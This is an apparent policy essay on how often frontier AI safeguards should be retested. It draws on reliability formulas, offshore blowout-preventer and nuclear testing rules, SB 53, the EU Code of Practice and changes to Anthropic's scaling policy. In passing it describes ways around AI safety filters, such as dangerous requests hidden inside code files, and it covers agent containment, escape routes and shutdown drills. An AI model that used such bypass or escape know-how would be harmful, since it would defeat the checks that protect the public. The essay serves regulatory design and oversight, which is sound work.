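OpenAI found the problem within days because users could see it in ordinary conversations. A weaker filter against biological weapons would not show up this way. Releasing an update gradually and watching the response is therefore a good way to catch visible faults, but it can miss latent failures.

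### When the law treats a model as changed

OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small". But SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires a developer to publish a new report only when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. These criteria are public, but each company sets its own. The wording also matters outside California. Scott Singer and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

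SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the GPT-4o update. Even if it had applied, it would not have required a test for flattery, because it is a disclosure law. The risk assessments that large developers summarise in their reports cover catastrophic risks, which Goodwin describes as those where a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

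In the EU, the rules for a changed model depend on who changed it. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, further training by the original developer does not create a new model, and the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life. The voluntary Code of Practice also sets out when the companies that sign it must retest. They must update their risk assessment if the reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold, for example because of further training or access to new tools. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

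Another company that modifies the model may take on a developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this normally happens if the company uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. This threshold is a poor guide to danger, because a company needs far less computing to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and none to switch off a filter.

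The Code also has lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier reference model. The developer must show that the new model does not score materially higher on relevant capability tests and has no known differences that would increase the risk. The developer then does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

That saves work, but the comparison is only as reliable as the assessment of the reference model. The reference model must either have had a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The Code also requires that the developer know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Even so, accepting an older model without a full assessment is too much like accepting a pipeline because it has not burst yet. A binding rule should accept only a fully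 tested model as the reference.

### A new tool and a weaker filter

Suppose a developer tests and releases a chat assistant in March. In June, without changing the model's weights, it wants to let the assistant run code and to loosen the filter on incoming requests because it blocks too many harmless chemistry questions.

One possible rule borrows California's wording and requires a retest of every "substantially modified" model. The developer could argue that it has not modified the model at all. A regulator could reply that the code tool lets the model do things it couldn't do in March, but a similar argument would be harder to make about the filter, which is separate from the model.

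Under a hypothetical rule based on the FDA's method, the plan approved in March lets the developer adjust the filter if it misses no more than 3 dangerous requests in a fresh set of 3,000. The plan doesn't mention new tools.

| Change | Retest if the model is "substantially modified" | Retest under the approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| Looser filter | Probably not due | Due, but no new approval needed if the filter passes |
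| Code tool | Open to dispute | Due, and the developer needs new approval |
| Both together | Open to dispute | Due for the combined system, with new approval |

The developer tests the looser filter alone, and it misses 2 of the 3,000 requests, which is a pass. Testers then switch on the code tool and hide the same requests inside program files, and 40 get through. The developer may release the looser filter but can't add the tool until the problem is fixed and the developer has obtained approval.

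The plan gives a clearer answer because it covers the whole system and sets the pass criterion before anyone proposes a change. But it takes more work in March, when the developer has to predict what it will want to change. A poor prediction would mean more applications later.

The rule also needs an exception for emergencies. When OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions on a Sunday night, a long wait for approval would have prolonged the harm. A developer should be free to tighten a safeguard or restore a tested version at once, but it should still test the result within a few days, because a stricter filter can interfere with another safeguard.

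### Use inside the company

Equipment sometimes goes into service before the tests required for entry are complete. Chernobyl's fourth reactor, for example, began operating with one commissioning test unfinished. This can easily happen with frontier AI, because many of the legal duties start only when people outside the company get access, and by then the model may have spent months writing the company's software.

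SB 53 partly covers this period. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use (Mayer Brown, 2025). It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The law does not define "extensively". Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

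These summaries may arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a developer sends one on March 1, lets its engineers use a new model from March 10, and releases it to the public on June 1. On a three-month schedule, the next summary is due on the day of the release.

EU law is less clear about internal use. Most of the AI Act's duties for these models depend on a company placing the model on the market. An explanatory recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but not what this means for a model that has never left the company. The Code of Practice's lighter evaluations during development fill part of this gap for companies that sign it.

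A mandate could instead tie the tests to what the model is allowed to do inside the company. A model that answers an engineer's questions poses less risk than one that edits the company's code, and one that runs unattended with access to the training systems poses more risk than either. The developer would have to retest containment and shutdown before granting each new permission.

A company can keep untested versions of a model in a closed environment, without access to its systems, and run the full evaluation only on those it wants to put to work. This answers an objection developers will raise, that they produce new versions too often to evaluate each one. A company with a new version every day certainly can't run a three-week evaluation on all of them.

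## Set the interval for in-service tests

A retest trigger helps only when somebody notices a change. Batteries run down and attackers learn new methods without anyone reporting it, so a mandate also needs a test interval, the longest time allowed between two in-service tests. A long interval can leave a fault hidden for months, but frequent tests take up staff time, may disable the safety function while they run, and can lead to hurried work. Reliability engineers balance these effects with a simple formula. Deriving it shows which assumptions must hold for a drafter to rely on it.

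### The basic formula

Suppose hidden faults arise in a safety function at a constant average rate λ (lambda) per hour. Every T hours someone tests the function, finds any fault and repairs it at once. The chance of a fault in one interval is about λT. The fault may arise early or late in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it, or T/2. The function's unavailability, meaning the share of time it would not work, is the chance of a fault multiplied by the average hidden time and divided by the length of the interval:

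unavailability ≈ λT × (T/2) ÷ T = λT/2

If λ is 0.00001 per hour, or one fault in about 11 years, and the function is tested every 1,000 hours, the unavailability is 0.5 percent. The function would be broken for about one in 200 demands made at random moments.

On this formula alone, more testing is always better. But many tests disable the function while they run, for example because a technician has to isolate a pump. If each test takes the function out of service for τ (tau) hours, that adds τ/T:

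unavailability ≈ λT/2 + τ/T

The first term grows as the interval gets longer, and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out, at λ/2 = τ/T², which gives T = √(2τ/λ). With the same λ and a two-hour outage, the best interval is √400,000, or about 632 hours (26 days), and the unavailability is 0.63 percent.

| Test interval | Hidden faults | Out of service for tests | Total unavailability |
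|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.08% | 1.19% | 1.27% |
| 14 days | 0.17% | 0.60% | 0.76% |
| 26 days | 0.31% | 0.32% | 0.63% |
| 60 days | 0.72% | 0.14% | 0.86% |
| 1 year | 4.38% | 0.02% | 4.40% |

Testing this function weekly would leave it out of action twice as often as testing it every 26 days. But doubling or halving the best interval raises total unavailability by only a quarter, and a drafter would have to misjudge λ by a factor of four to set the interval that far off.

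The outage term applies only if the danger continues during the test. When a crew stops drilling to test a blowout preventer, the outage costs money but doesn't reduce protection, so the dispute over that interval is largely about lost production.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that λ stays constant, that the test finds every fault and causes none, that repair is immediate and complete, and that λT is well below 1. It also assumes that a demand is no more likely when the function is broken than when it works. This last assumption is reasonable for a smoke alarm, since a dead battery doesn't make a kitchen fire more likely.

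Some departures from the formula's assumptions are easy to correct for. If a repair takes r hours and the danger continues meanwhile, the unavailability rises by about λr. If parts wear out, λ rises with age, so the interval should be shortened. The formula gives an average, but the risk is highest just before a test, when the chance of a hidden fault is λT, twice the average.

That peak matters when two layers back each other up, because testing both on the same day makes them reach it together. For two independent layers with the same λ, the chance that both are broken then averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. Testing them alternately, half an interval apart, lowers this to 5(λT)²/24, a reduction of more than a third with no extra tests.

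Estimating λ is harder. As with the 3/n bound for clean test runs, if equipment has run for a total time t without a fault, λ could still be as high as 3/t at 95 percent confidence. Showing that a valve fails no more than 0.02 times a year therefore takes about 150 fault-free valve-years. A company would need 150 similar valves to collect that record in one year.

Pooling data across companies would help, but Argonne National Laboratory found that offshore companies did not routinely share reliability data on blowout preventer parts. Argonne's data also came only from rigs that tested every 14 days, so it had to model the effects of a longer interval. It suggested pilot programmes to check the model against experience, which seems a sensible condition for any large extension of the interval.

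### When the test misses some faults

Most tests have incomplete coverage. Let c be the share of faults that the routine test reveals, and suppose that a full overhaul every L years finds and repairs the rest. The faults within the test's reach stay hidden for T/2 on average, and the others for L/2:

unavailability ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

A shutdown valve might have λ = 0.02 a year, a yearly test that reveals 70 percent of faults, and an overhaul every ten years. The faults that the test can reveal contribute 0.007 to the valve's average probability of failure on demand, and the faults it misses contribute 0.030, more than four times as much. The table compares three ways to lower this probability.

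| Arrangement | Tested part | Untested part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test, 70% coverage, overhaul every 10 years | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Test every month instead | 0.0006 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| Overhaul every 5 years instead | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Raise coverage to 90% instead | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

Testing twelve times as often reduces the unavailability by about a sixth, while using the better test halves it. Likewise, closing the Deepwater Horizon's shear ram daily instead of weekly would still have left the deadman's faults hidden, because those tests used a different circuit. A drafter who wants more safety from a testing mandate should therefore look at coverage before shortening the interval.

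### Time, use, condition or risk

An interval in days is the easiest kind to enforce, since an inspector needs only a calendar and the test record. It works best for faults that build up with time, such as corrosion or a battery running down. Airlines inspect landing gear after a set number of landings as well as by date, because each landing strains the metal.

Preventer seals also wear mainly through use and harsh conditions. Argonne proposed that crews record how often they close each seal and what it is exposed to in the well, and compare these records with preset limits. It also proposed looking for trends in digital pressure records. Such trends can show that a seal is holding pressure slightly less well at each test, even if it still passes. When the interval is based on condition, these measurements determine whether the next test is moved earlier or later. But condition monitoring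 covers only what the sensors measure, and the Deepwater Horizon had no sensor for a reversed coil.

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, start with what happens if the function fails, which none of the methods above considers. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for their automatic safety systems, a company first decides how much a safety function must reduce the risk of an accident, which gives the function a target called a safety integrity level. At level 1, the average chance of failing on demand must be between 0.01 and 0.1, and at level 2 between 0.001 and 0.01. The company then calculates how often it must test to meet the target, and reconsiders the interval as test records and plant experience accumulate.

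A company that overstates test coverage can claim a higher safety level than its system meets. An engineer who assumed that a six-monthly test of the shutdown valve found every fault would calculate 0.02 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.005 and claim level 2. With 70 percent coverage and an overhaul every ten years, the figure is 0.0335, which is only level 1.

US nuclear plants have traditionally followed fixed test intervals set in their licences and the engineering code. According to *Inservice Testing of Pumps and Valves*, a 2010 draft guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a plant can ask the regulator to authorise an alternative to a code requirement. Many plants now set their surveillance test intervals through risk-based programmes. A plant that wants a longer interval uses a model of possible accidents to estimate how much the change would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor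 core. The NRC considers an increase below one in a million very small. A panel of plant experts reviews the proposal, and the plant monitors the equipment after the change.

If a pump with λ = 0.00001 per hour moves from monthly to quarterly tests, its unavailability rises by about 0.0073. If the plant needs the pump once in 100 years, and other equipment protects the core in 99 of 100 cases when the pump fails, the yearly chance of core damage rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.0073, or about 0.7 in a million. If the other equipment worked in only 9 of 10 cases, the increase would be about 7 in a million, and the plant would find quarterly tests much harder to justify. An equally reliable pump therefore needs more frequent tests when the equipment backing it up is less reliable.

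Risk-based intervals make sense in principle for frontier AI, because a failed biological weapons filter could do far more harm than a failed spam filter. Nobody has an accident model for an AI developer comparable to a nuclear plant's, so the data cannot support precise intervals. A regulator could instead rank functions by the harm a failure would cause and test the top group most often.

### How Anthropic changed its interval

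The *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is a useful case because the company has published its reasons for changing the schedule. The table draws on the changelog and text of version 3.4 (2026).

| Version | What set the schedule |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Three months |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training |
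| 3.0, February 2026 | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same reports, plus a separate analysis for some models that pose significantly greater risks |

Effective compute combines the computing used in training with the efficiency of the training method. Doubling both raises effective compute fourfold. A test tied to effective compute works like one with an interval based on use, because it comes due after a certain amount of progress, however long that takes. The six-month limit covers improvements that training compute does not measure, such as better tools and prompting.

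Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because the shorter schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thoroughness and better methods. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

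The coverage formula shows why a slower schedule can be better. In an invented example, new ways to draw dangerous help from a model appear at a rate of 0.1 a year, and a thorough outside study every two years catches whatever the routine evaluations miss. A hurried evaluation every three months that catches half of them gives an unavailability of 5.6 percent, while a careful one every six months that catches 80 percent gives 4 percent. Anthropic has not published figures showing that its six-monthly evaluations caught more. It also relaxed the limit soon after missing it, and a regulator should not accept such a change without evidence. A law could avoid the choice between frequency and thoroughness by requiring a short automated evaluation every three months and a thorough one every six, as rig crews do when they function test a blowout preventer between pressure tests.

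Version 3.0 set a schedule for publishing reports instead of running tests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the new commitment to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. The policy no longer includes the fourfold-compute trigger. Version 3.4 requires each report to include evaluation results but sets no maximum age for them, so limiting the time between reports is a weaker safeguard than limiting the time between tests.

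The reports can also lag behind the models. Each one describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If a report published on July 31 covers models in use on July 1, a model that the company starts using internally on July 2 may not be covered until the next report on January 31, seven months later. Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, but the policy sets no deadline for determining this.

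A disagreement in autumn 2026 showed how this can matter. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view on November 5, just over 16 weeks after July 15.

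Five days later, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met a threshold in its policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's doubt does not prove the August assessment wrong. But if a threshold triggers legal duties, the developer should have to send a borderline result to the regulator within days, whatever the date of the next public report. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News item relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company was also considering a further revision of its policy in November.

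### Periodic updates under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice combines triggers with dates. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) has signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their risk mitigations work. It also calls for lighter evaluations, which continue after release, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin stresses. Signatories choose the trigger points for these evaluations, which can include time, but the Code sets no common maximum interval between them. A signatory must also complete a full risk assessment again before it updates its report on a model.

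It does set an interval for the reports. A signatory must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. One of the exceptions covers a model whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report. But the developer may not know that a model's capabilities have changed until someone tests it with the latest techniques, so a binding rule should require at least a short evaluation before a developer can claim this exception.

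The developer's safety framework, the document that sets out how it assesses and manages risk, has a longer review cycle. Signatories must reassess it at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have doubts about it, according to the law firm BCLP. This yearly review checks whether the framework is still suitable and does not test the filter, so it should not count towards the filter's test interval.

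### What plays the part of λ for AI

Each function of an AI system has its own λ. For a filter, λ is the rate at which people find new ways around it. For a capability evaluation, λ depends on progress in prompting and tools, including tools that outsiders build around a model without telling the developer. For shutdown, the main sources of hidden faults are new data centres missing from the list and staff who have changed jobs.

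A filter is the easiest to quantify. Suppose that, according to a developer's records, someone finds a new reliable way around its filter about once every two months, so λ is 0.5 a month. The simple formula fails here because it gives an unavailability of 150 percent for a six-month interval. The exact version, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), gives 68 percent. With monthly tests the figure is 21 percent, with weekly tests 5.5 percent, and with daily tests 0.8 percent. So a six-month interval that might suit a capability evaluation would leave this filter open to bypass for most of the year.

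These figures assume that each test finds the new method and that the developer closes the gap immediately. If a fix takes a week, the filter is open about 11 percent of the time even with daily tests. A one-day fix lowers this to about 2.4 percent. Once testing is frequent, further gains have to come from faster repairs, so the mandate needs a repair deadline as well as a test interval.

Daily tests are realistic only if software does most of the testing. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties, run between April and September 2026, that paid outsiders for finding weaknesses. It concluded that it had met its goal of at least matching the participants' combined findings. Anthropic judged its own result, and a system that matches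 past participants may still miss a new kind of attack. Even so, automation could make tests easy enough to run often that the main limit becomes the range of attacks they cover.

The table suggests starting points for the six functions that a frontier AI mandate should cover. No failure data support these numbers yet, so a regulator should expect to change them.

| What to test | What puts an old result out of date | Starting interval |
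|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Better prompts, more attempts, outside tools | Short automated evaluation every 3 months; full one every 6 months or after a set rise in effective compute, whichever comes first |
| Refusal and filtering | New ways around the filter | Automated attacks every day; specialist attackers every 3 months |
| Misuse monitoring | New patterns of misuse, more alerts per reviewer | Unannounced test accounts every month |
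| Security of weights | New software flaws, changes in staff access | Automated scans every day; hired intruders every year |
| Containment of agents | New escape methods, settings that drift from the tested ones | Known escape routes every week; specialist attempts every 3 months |
| Shutdown | Copies missing from the list, staff turnover | Drill every 3 months, sometimes at night |

### Where the formula stops working

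A constant λ is a poor assumption for AI. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If λ for some function rose by the same factor, the developer would have to cut a six-month interval to a little over three months to keep λT/2 the same. METR measured progress at only one company, and new attacks on filters may follow a different pattern. But any interval set in months will become less suitable as the pace changes, so the rule should also require a test after a stated amount of measured progress.

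Software security has a precedent for shortening a deadline when flaws are found faster. From January 2027, Anthropic will generally publish serious flaws it finds in other organisations' software 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. The company's reason, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), is that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. A weakness in an AI filter may stay private for less time for the same reason.

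The assumption about demands fails more badly. A fire breaks out regardless of whether the smoke alarm works, but attackers look for times when a filter isn't working. In the example with weekly tests, someone who makes one attempt at a random moment has about a 1 in 18 chance of finding the filter open. Someone who follows the forums where people share new methods can wait for the next method and use it the same day, as can every other reader. The average unavailability is therefore a poor guide to the expected harm. For functions that face attackers, the rule should limit how long any single hole may stay open. The developer should also record when each method first appeared, when it was detected and when the fix went live.

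The formula also assumes that a repair restores the function. This assumption fails for a model whose weights have been published, because the developer cannot recall them. Later tests can warn the public about such a model, but no test interval can limit how long the danger lasts.

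## Deal with tests that stop production

To pressure test a blowout preventer, a crew has to stop drilling while the company keeps paying for the rig. The interval formula includes the time that the safety function is unavailable during a test, but not this expense. The expense gives the operator a reason to test less often than the public would want.

### Why operators prefer long intervals

Suppose each test costs C, including lost production. Hidden faults arise at rate λ, so a function tested every T years is broken for a share λT/2 of the time. If demands arrive at rate D and each failed demand causes a loss H, the yearly cost is:

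cost ≈ C/T + λDHT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at T = √(2C/(λDH)).

This is the best interval for everyone together. An operator that bears only a fraction f of the loss will replace H with fH and prefer an interval 1/√f times as long, which is ten times as long when f is 1 percent. Operators rarely bear the whole loss, because a company can't lose more than it owns and some victims never manage to claim. A manager who expects to change jobs next year may bear even less.

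In an invented example, a test costs $200,000, a hidden fault arises once in 5 years, a demand comes once in 10 years, and a failed demand does $5 billion of damage.

| Share of the loss the operator bears | Interval it prefers | Tests, per year | Expected damage, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 days | $3.2 million | $3.2 million | $6.3 million |
| 25% | 46 days | $1.6 million | $6.3 million | $7.9 million |
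| 10% | 73 days | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $11.0 million |
| 1% | 231 days | $0.3 million | $31.6 million | $31.9 million |

The operator in the last row tests every 231 days instead of every 23, which saves it about $2.6 million a year, net of its own share of the extra damage. Everyone else can expect to lose about $28 million more.

Cheaper tests would help, but that operator would choose the 23-day interval voluntarily only if a test cost $2,000. So the law has to set the interval, and even then the operator gains whenever a test is postponed or made easier. It also gains if the regulator underestimates λ, since an estimate of a quarter of the true value doubles the interval the formula gives. Since operators usually hold the failure data, a drafter should ask who collected the figures behind any request to test less often.

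The model leaves out some legitimate reasons for testing less, such as wear on the equipment and danger to the people running the test. Both came up in the long dispute over blowout preventers.

### From 7 days to 14

Until the late 1990s, US rules required a pressure test of the blowout preventer every 7 days. In 1992 the offshore industry asked to extend the interval to 14 days. The regulator at the time, the Minerals Management Service, began to allow 14 days case by case while it looked for evidence, according to its 1997 proposed rule, *Blowout Preventer (BOP) Testing Requirements for Drilling and Completion Operations*.

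The service's inspectors first reviewed test charts on rigs in mid-1993. The service then collected test records from wells drilled between January and October 1994. Both reviews showed higher failure rates than the industry had cited. The service decided that the first review had not measured performance accurately. After discussing the second with the industry, it decided that it needed another study, with the industry involved from the start. Five trade associations joined the group that designed the study, paid for it and hired the contractor, Tetrahedron.

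Tetrahedron's study, finished in December 1996, found no statistical difference in failure rates between blowout preventers tested at intervals of up to 7 days and those tested at 8 to 14 days. On January 31, 1997, the Minerals Management Service told operators that they could start using the longer interval. It published the proposed rule for comment in July, and its *Blowout Preventer (BOP) Testing Requirements for Drilling and Completion Operations* (1998) made the change permanent from June 30, 1998. The service expected the longer interval to save $35 million to $46 million a year.

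If hidden faults built up steadily, about twice as many should turn up after two weeks as after one. Tetrahedron's finding of no difference could mean that the passage of time matters little and weekly pressure tests were mostly wasted, but it could also mean that the study was too small to detect a real difference. Suppose 2 percent of tests fail after one week and 4 percent after two. With 200 tests in each group, the expected result is 4 failures against 8, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. A study would need more than 1,100 tests in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

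The way the service obtained its evidence is also a concern. The regulator twice got an answer the industry disputed, and then let the industry help design the third study. The first two reviews may well have had faults, and industry experts were probably needed to interpret the records. But it would have been better to agree in advance on the study's method and size, and on what result would justify the longer interval.

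The rule's other provisions were better than the evidence for it. The service added a weekly function test, which takes little time. It also stopped granting routine extensions, and a two-week limit that operators keep is easier to defend than a one-week limit that is often extended. Under the 7-day rule, operators had often obtained two or more extra days to finish with a worn drill bit or reach a convenient depth. Under the 14-day rule, the service's policy was to refuse extensions unless the operator was dealing with a well-control problem and could not test safely.

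### The case for 21 days

The industry's Standard 53 calls for a pressure test every 21 days. In a 2018 letter, *Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Revisions*, the American Petroleum Institute and six other trade groups asked BSEE to adopt that interval. The groups argued that 21 days had proved reliable worldwide and that the 14-day rule meant 53 percent more testing a year, with correspondingly more wear on the seals. They proposed a pilot programme to compare the two intervals if BSEE disagreed.

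The 53 percent figure seems to come from comparing 26 whole tests a year with 17, since the intervals give 50 percent. The claim about wear needs a larger correction, because crews also close the preventer in weekly function tests. Over six weeks, a 14-day schedule has three pressure tests, with function tests in the other three weeks, while a 21-day schedule has two pressure tests and four function tests. On the 21-day schedule, the seals would spend less time under pressure, but crews would close them about as often.

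Evidence from other countries is more persuasive. JPT, a magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reports that Brazil, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Denmark require tests every 21 days. It also reports that one comment to BSEE compared reliability under the two intervals and found no reduction with less frequent tests. BSEE did not dispute the statistics. But according to JPT, these countries also regulate differently. The United Kingdom, for example, has independent specialists check a company's safety-critical equipment, which might make up for less frequent tests.

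In a 2019 study for BSEE, Argonne National Laboratory estimated that testing every 21 days would save the industry an average of $410 million a year over ten years, and testing every 28 days $600 million, the largest figures in the debate. Argonne also expected less frequent testing to make the work safer, because crews would handle high-pressure equipment less often and have fewer chances to leave a valve in the wrong position after a test. It expected little effect on the reliability of the seals.

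That last conclusion matters most and has the weakest support. Argonne had data only from rigs on the 14-day schedule, and had difficulty extracting failures from the operators' weekly reports. Nobody had good figures on how quickly repeated use wears out seals, or clear guidance on which events in a well damage them. BSEE reported in 2019 that its director had cited the study in testimony. The agency later explained that the study had gone online by mistake without its disclaimer.

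The Macondo disaster cost BP more than $60 billion. On a rough calculation, if the longer interval caused one extra $60 billion disaster about every 146 years, the losses would cancel the saving of $410 million a year. Counting blowouts could not reveal so small a change in risk, so the evidence has to come from component faults, on which Argonne had little data.

In 2019 BSEE kept the 14-day test interval but let operators apply for a 21-day one. Offshore Energy's *USA*, a news report, notes that some comments asked for a return to 7 days and others objected to the lack of data on 21-day intervals. BSEE responded to the second group by making the longer interval conditional on monitoring.

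The option was still in force in August 2026. The eCFR text requires a plan to collect continuous readings from the preventer's control system, analyse them as they arrive, and compare them with past data. The plan must also cover how one fault could lead to others, and include tracking of every failure to identify recurring ones. The operator sends BSEE the data every quarter. If the plan contains all this and follows recognised practice, BSEE "will approve" the request. The American Petroleum Institute notes in a factsheet on the revised rule that the monitoring terms go beyond the industry standard.

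These terms are the right kind of bargain, because the operator gets fewer interruptions in return for supplying the missing evidence. But the rule does not require a good test record before approval, and approval does not end automatically when a preventer starts to fail. A district manager can order more frequent tests, but only after noticing the problem. A drafter could instead return the operator to testing every 14 days after any failed pressure test, until three tests in a row pass. The regulator should also publish the pooled results so that the next dispute does not start with the same gaps in the data.

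### Postponed, late and missed tests

Nuclear operators face similar conflicts because closing some valves while the reactor is running would disturb it. The ASME code normally requires valve tests every three months. If a full test is impractical while the reactor is running, the plant may move the valve part of the way and leave the full test until a cold shutdown. If a full test is also impractical during cold shutdown, it can wait until the plant refuels, typically every 18 or 24 months.

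A plant can easily start calling a test "impractical" when it is only inconvenient, so it should have to record, for each valve, what would go wrong if the valve were tested while the plant is running. Postponing a shutdown also postpones every test scheduled for it, so each deferred test needs its own final date.

Grace periods deal with smaller clashes. Under the NRC's standard technical specifications, a plant can usually exceed a test interval by 25 percent, which gives a 92-day test another 23 days. A plant that uses the full grace period every time tests every 115 days. Older licences prevented this by limiting the total of any three consecutive intervals to 3.25 times the normal interval, or 299 days in this case instead of 345. The NRC began dropping that limit in 1989, partly because it could force a plant to test at a bad time. A simpler safeguard is to count every due date from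 the original schedule, so that if a test is done 20 days late, the next is due 72 days later.

When a plant discovers that it has missed a test altogether, the standard specifications give it 24 hours or the length of the normal test interval, whichever is longer, to do the test. They allow this delay because most equipment would have passed and a sudden shutdown has risks of its own. If the plant needs more than 24 hours, it must assess and manage the risk. If the test fails or the time runs out, it must treat the equipment as out of order. A plant could abuse this rule by waiting until a convenient time to "discover" a missed test. The regulator can make this harder by requiring a report of every missed test, with the date when anyone first had the information that revealed it.

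Partial tests let production continue. In a refinery, an operator can move a shutdown valve a tenth of the way to show that it is not stuck, but this doesn't show that the valve would close fully or seal. If the valve develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year and gets a full test every four years, it will be broken 4 percent of the time. Adding a partial test every three months that catches 60 percent of faults lowers this to about 1.8 percent. If the company then uses good partial results to justify a full test only every eight years, the figure rises to about 3.4 percent, which erases most of the gain. The rule should therefore set separate intervals for full and partial tests.

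An operator with a spare pump can test one while the other is ready to run. This works only if the operator first checks that the second pump is ready, and returns the first to service promptly. Companies may be tempted to put off repairing a broken unit because they have a spare. Nuclear licences limit this by setting a maximum time, often 72 hours, that one of two units may be out of service before the plant must begin to shut down.

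Waivers cover everything else, but they can weaken a rule without anyone formally changing it. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, mentions reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers to its 2016 rule by the time it published a revised version in 2019. The number alone doesn't show abuse. The trade groups' 2018 letter points out that BSEE had approved departures from one drilling requirement because the figure in the rule did not suit every well. But an outsider could not have learned from the 2016 rule what any given rig had to do.

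Standard conditions make waivers easier to control. The NRC's 2010 draft guide describes a public list of alternatives to parts of the ASME code. A plant may use a listed alternative without asking if it adopts the alternative in full and meets any conditions the NRC has attached. A plant that wants to use an unlisted alternative must apply, and any approval covers only that plant. If the NRC later adds that alternative to its list, the plant must meet the listed conditions to keep using it.

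A testing mandate could copy this and give each waiver an end date and a substitute protection, such as lower pressure or fewer users. BSEE was similarly strict about late failure investigations in its 2019 rule. It refused a blanket extension, and an operator that needs more time must apply and explain how it will finish. When many operators need the same waiver, the regulator should change the rule in public.

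### Delay before release is different from interruption

Most tests of a frontier model don't interrupt service, because testers can attack a filter or run a capability evaluation on one copy while customers use the others. These tests take staff time and computing power but no downtime, so the developer has little need for the grace periods that suit a reactor. If a developer misses its daily automated test of a biological weapons filter, it can reasonably have 24 hours to run the test before it must treat the filter as failed.

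Tests before release differ because the developer may lose sales every day it waits. The delay costs the developer more than the public, since a customer who buys from a rival still gets a service. In the interval formula, if a test costs the developer four times what it costs the public, the developer's preferred interval between tests is twice the best one for the public. If the developer also bears only 1 percent of the loss from failures, its preferred interval is 20 times the best one. A rule that makes every competitor wait removes part of this pressure, since nobody gains customers by skipping the test.

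The best-known reports of shortened evaluations concern OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were finished. One member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough, though the schedule was tight. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

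In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to assess some of OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR, which evaluated the company's o3 model before its release that month, also said it had worked for a relatively short time, and it expected that more effort would get better performance from the model.

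In another case, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety documentation until about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release and had planned to publish the documentation once the model became generally available.

The two newspaper reports rely largely on unnamed sources. A shorter test also isn't necessarily worse, because software can now try more attacks in a night than a team once managed in a month. But people still need time to learn what a new model can do. One tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

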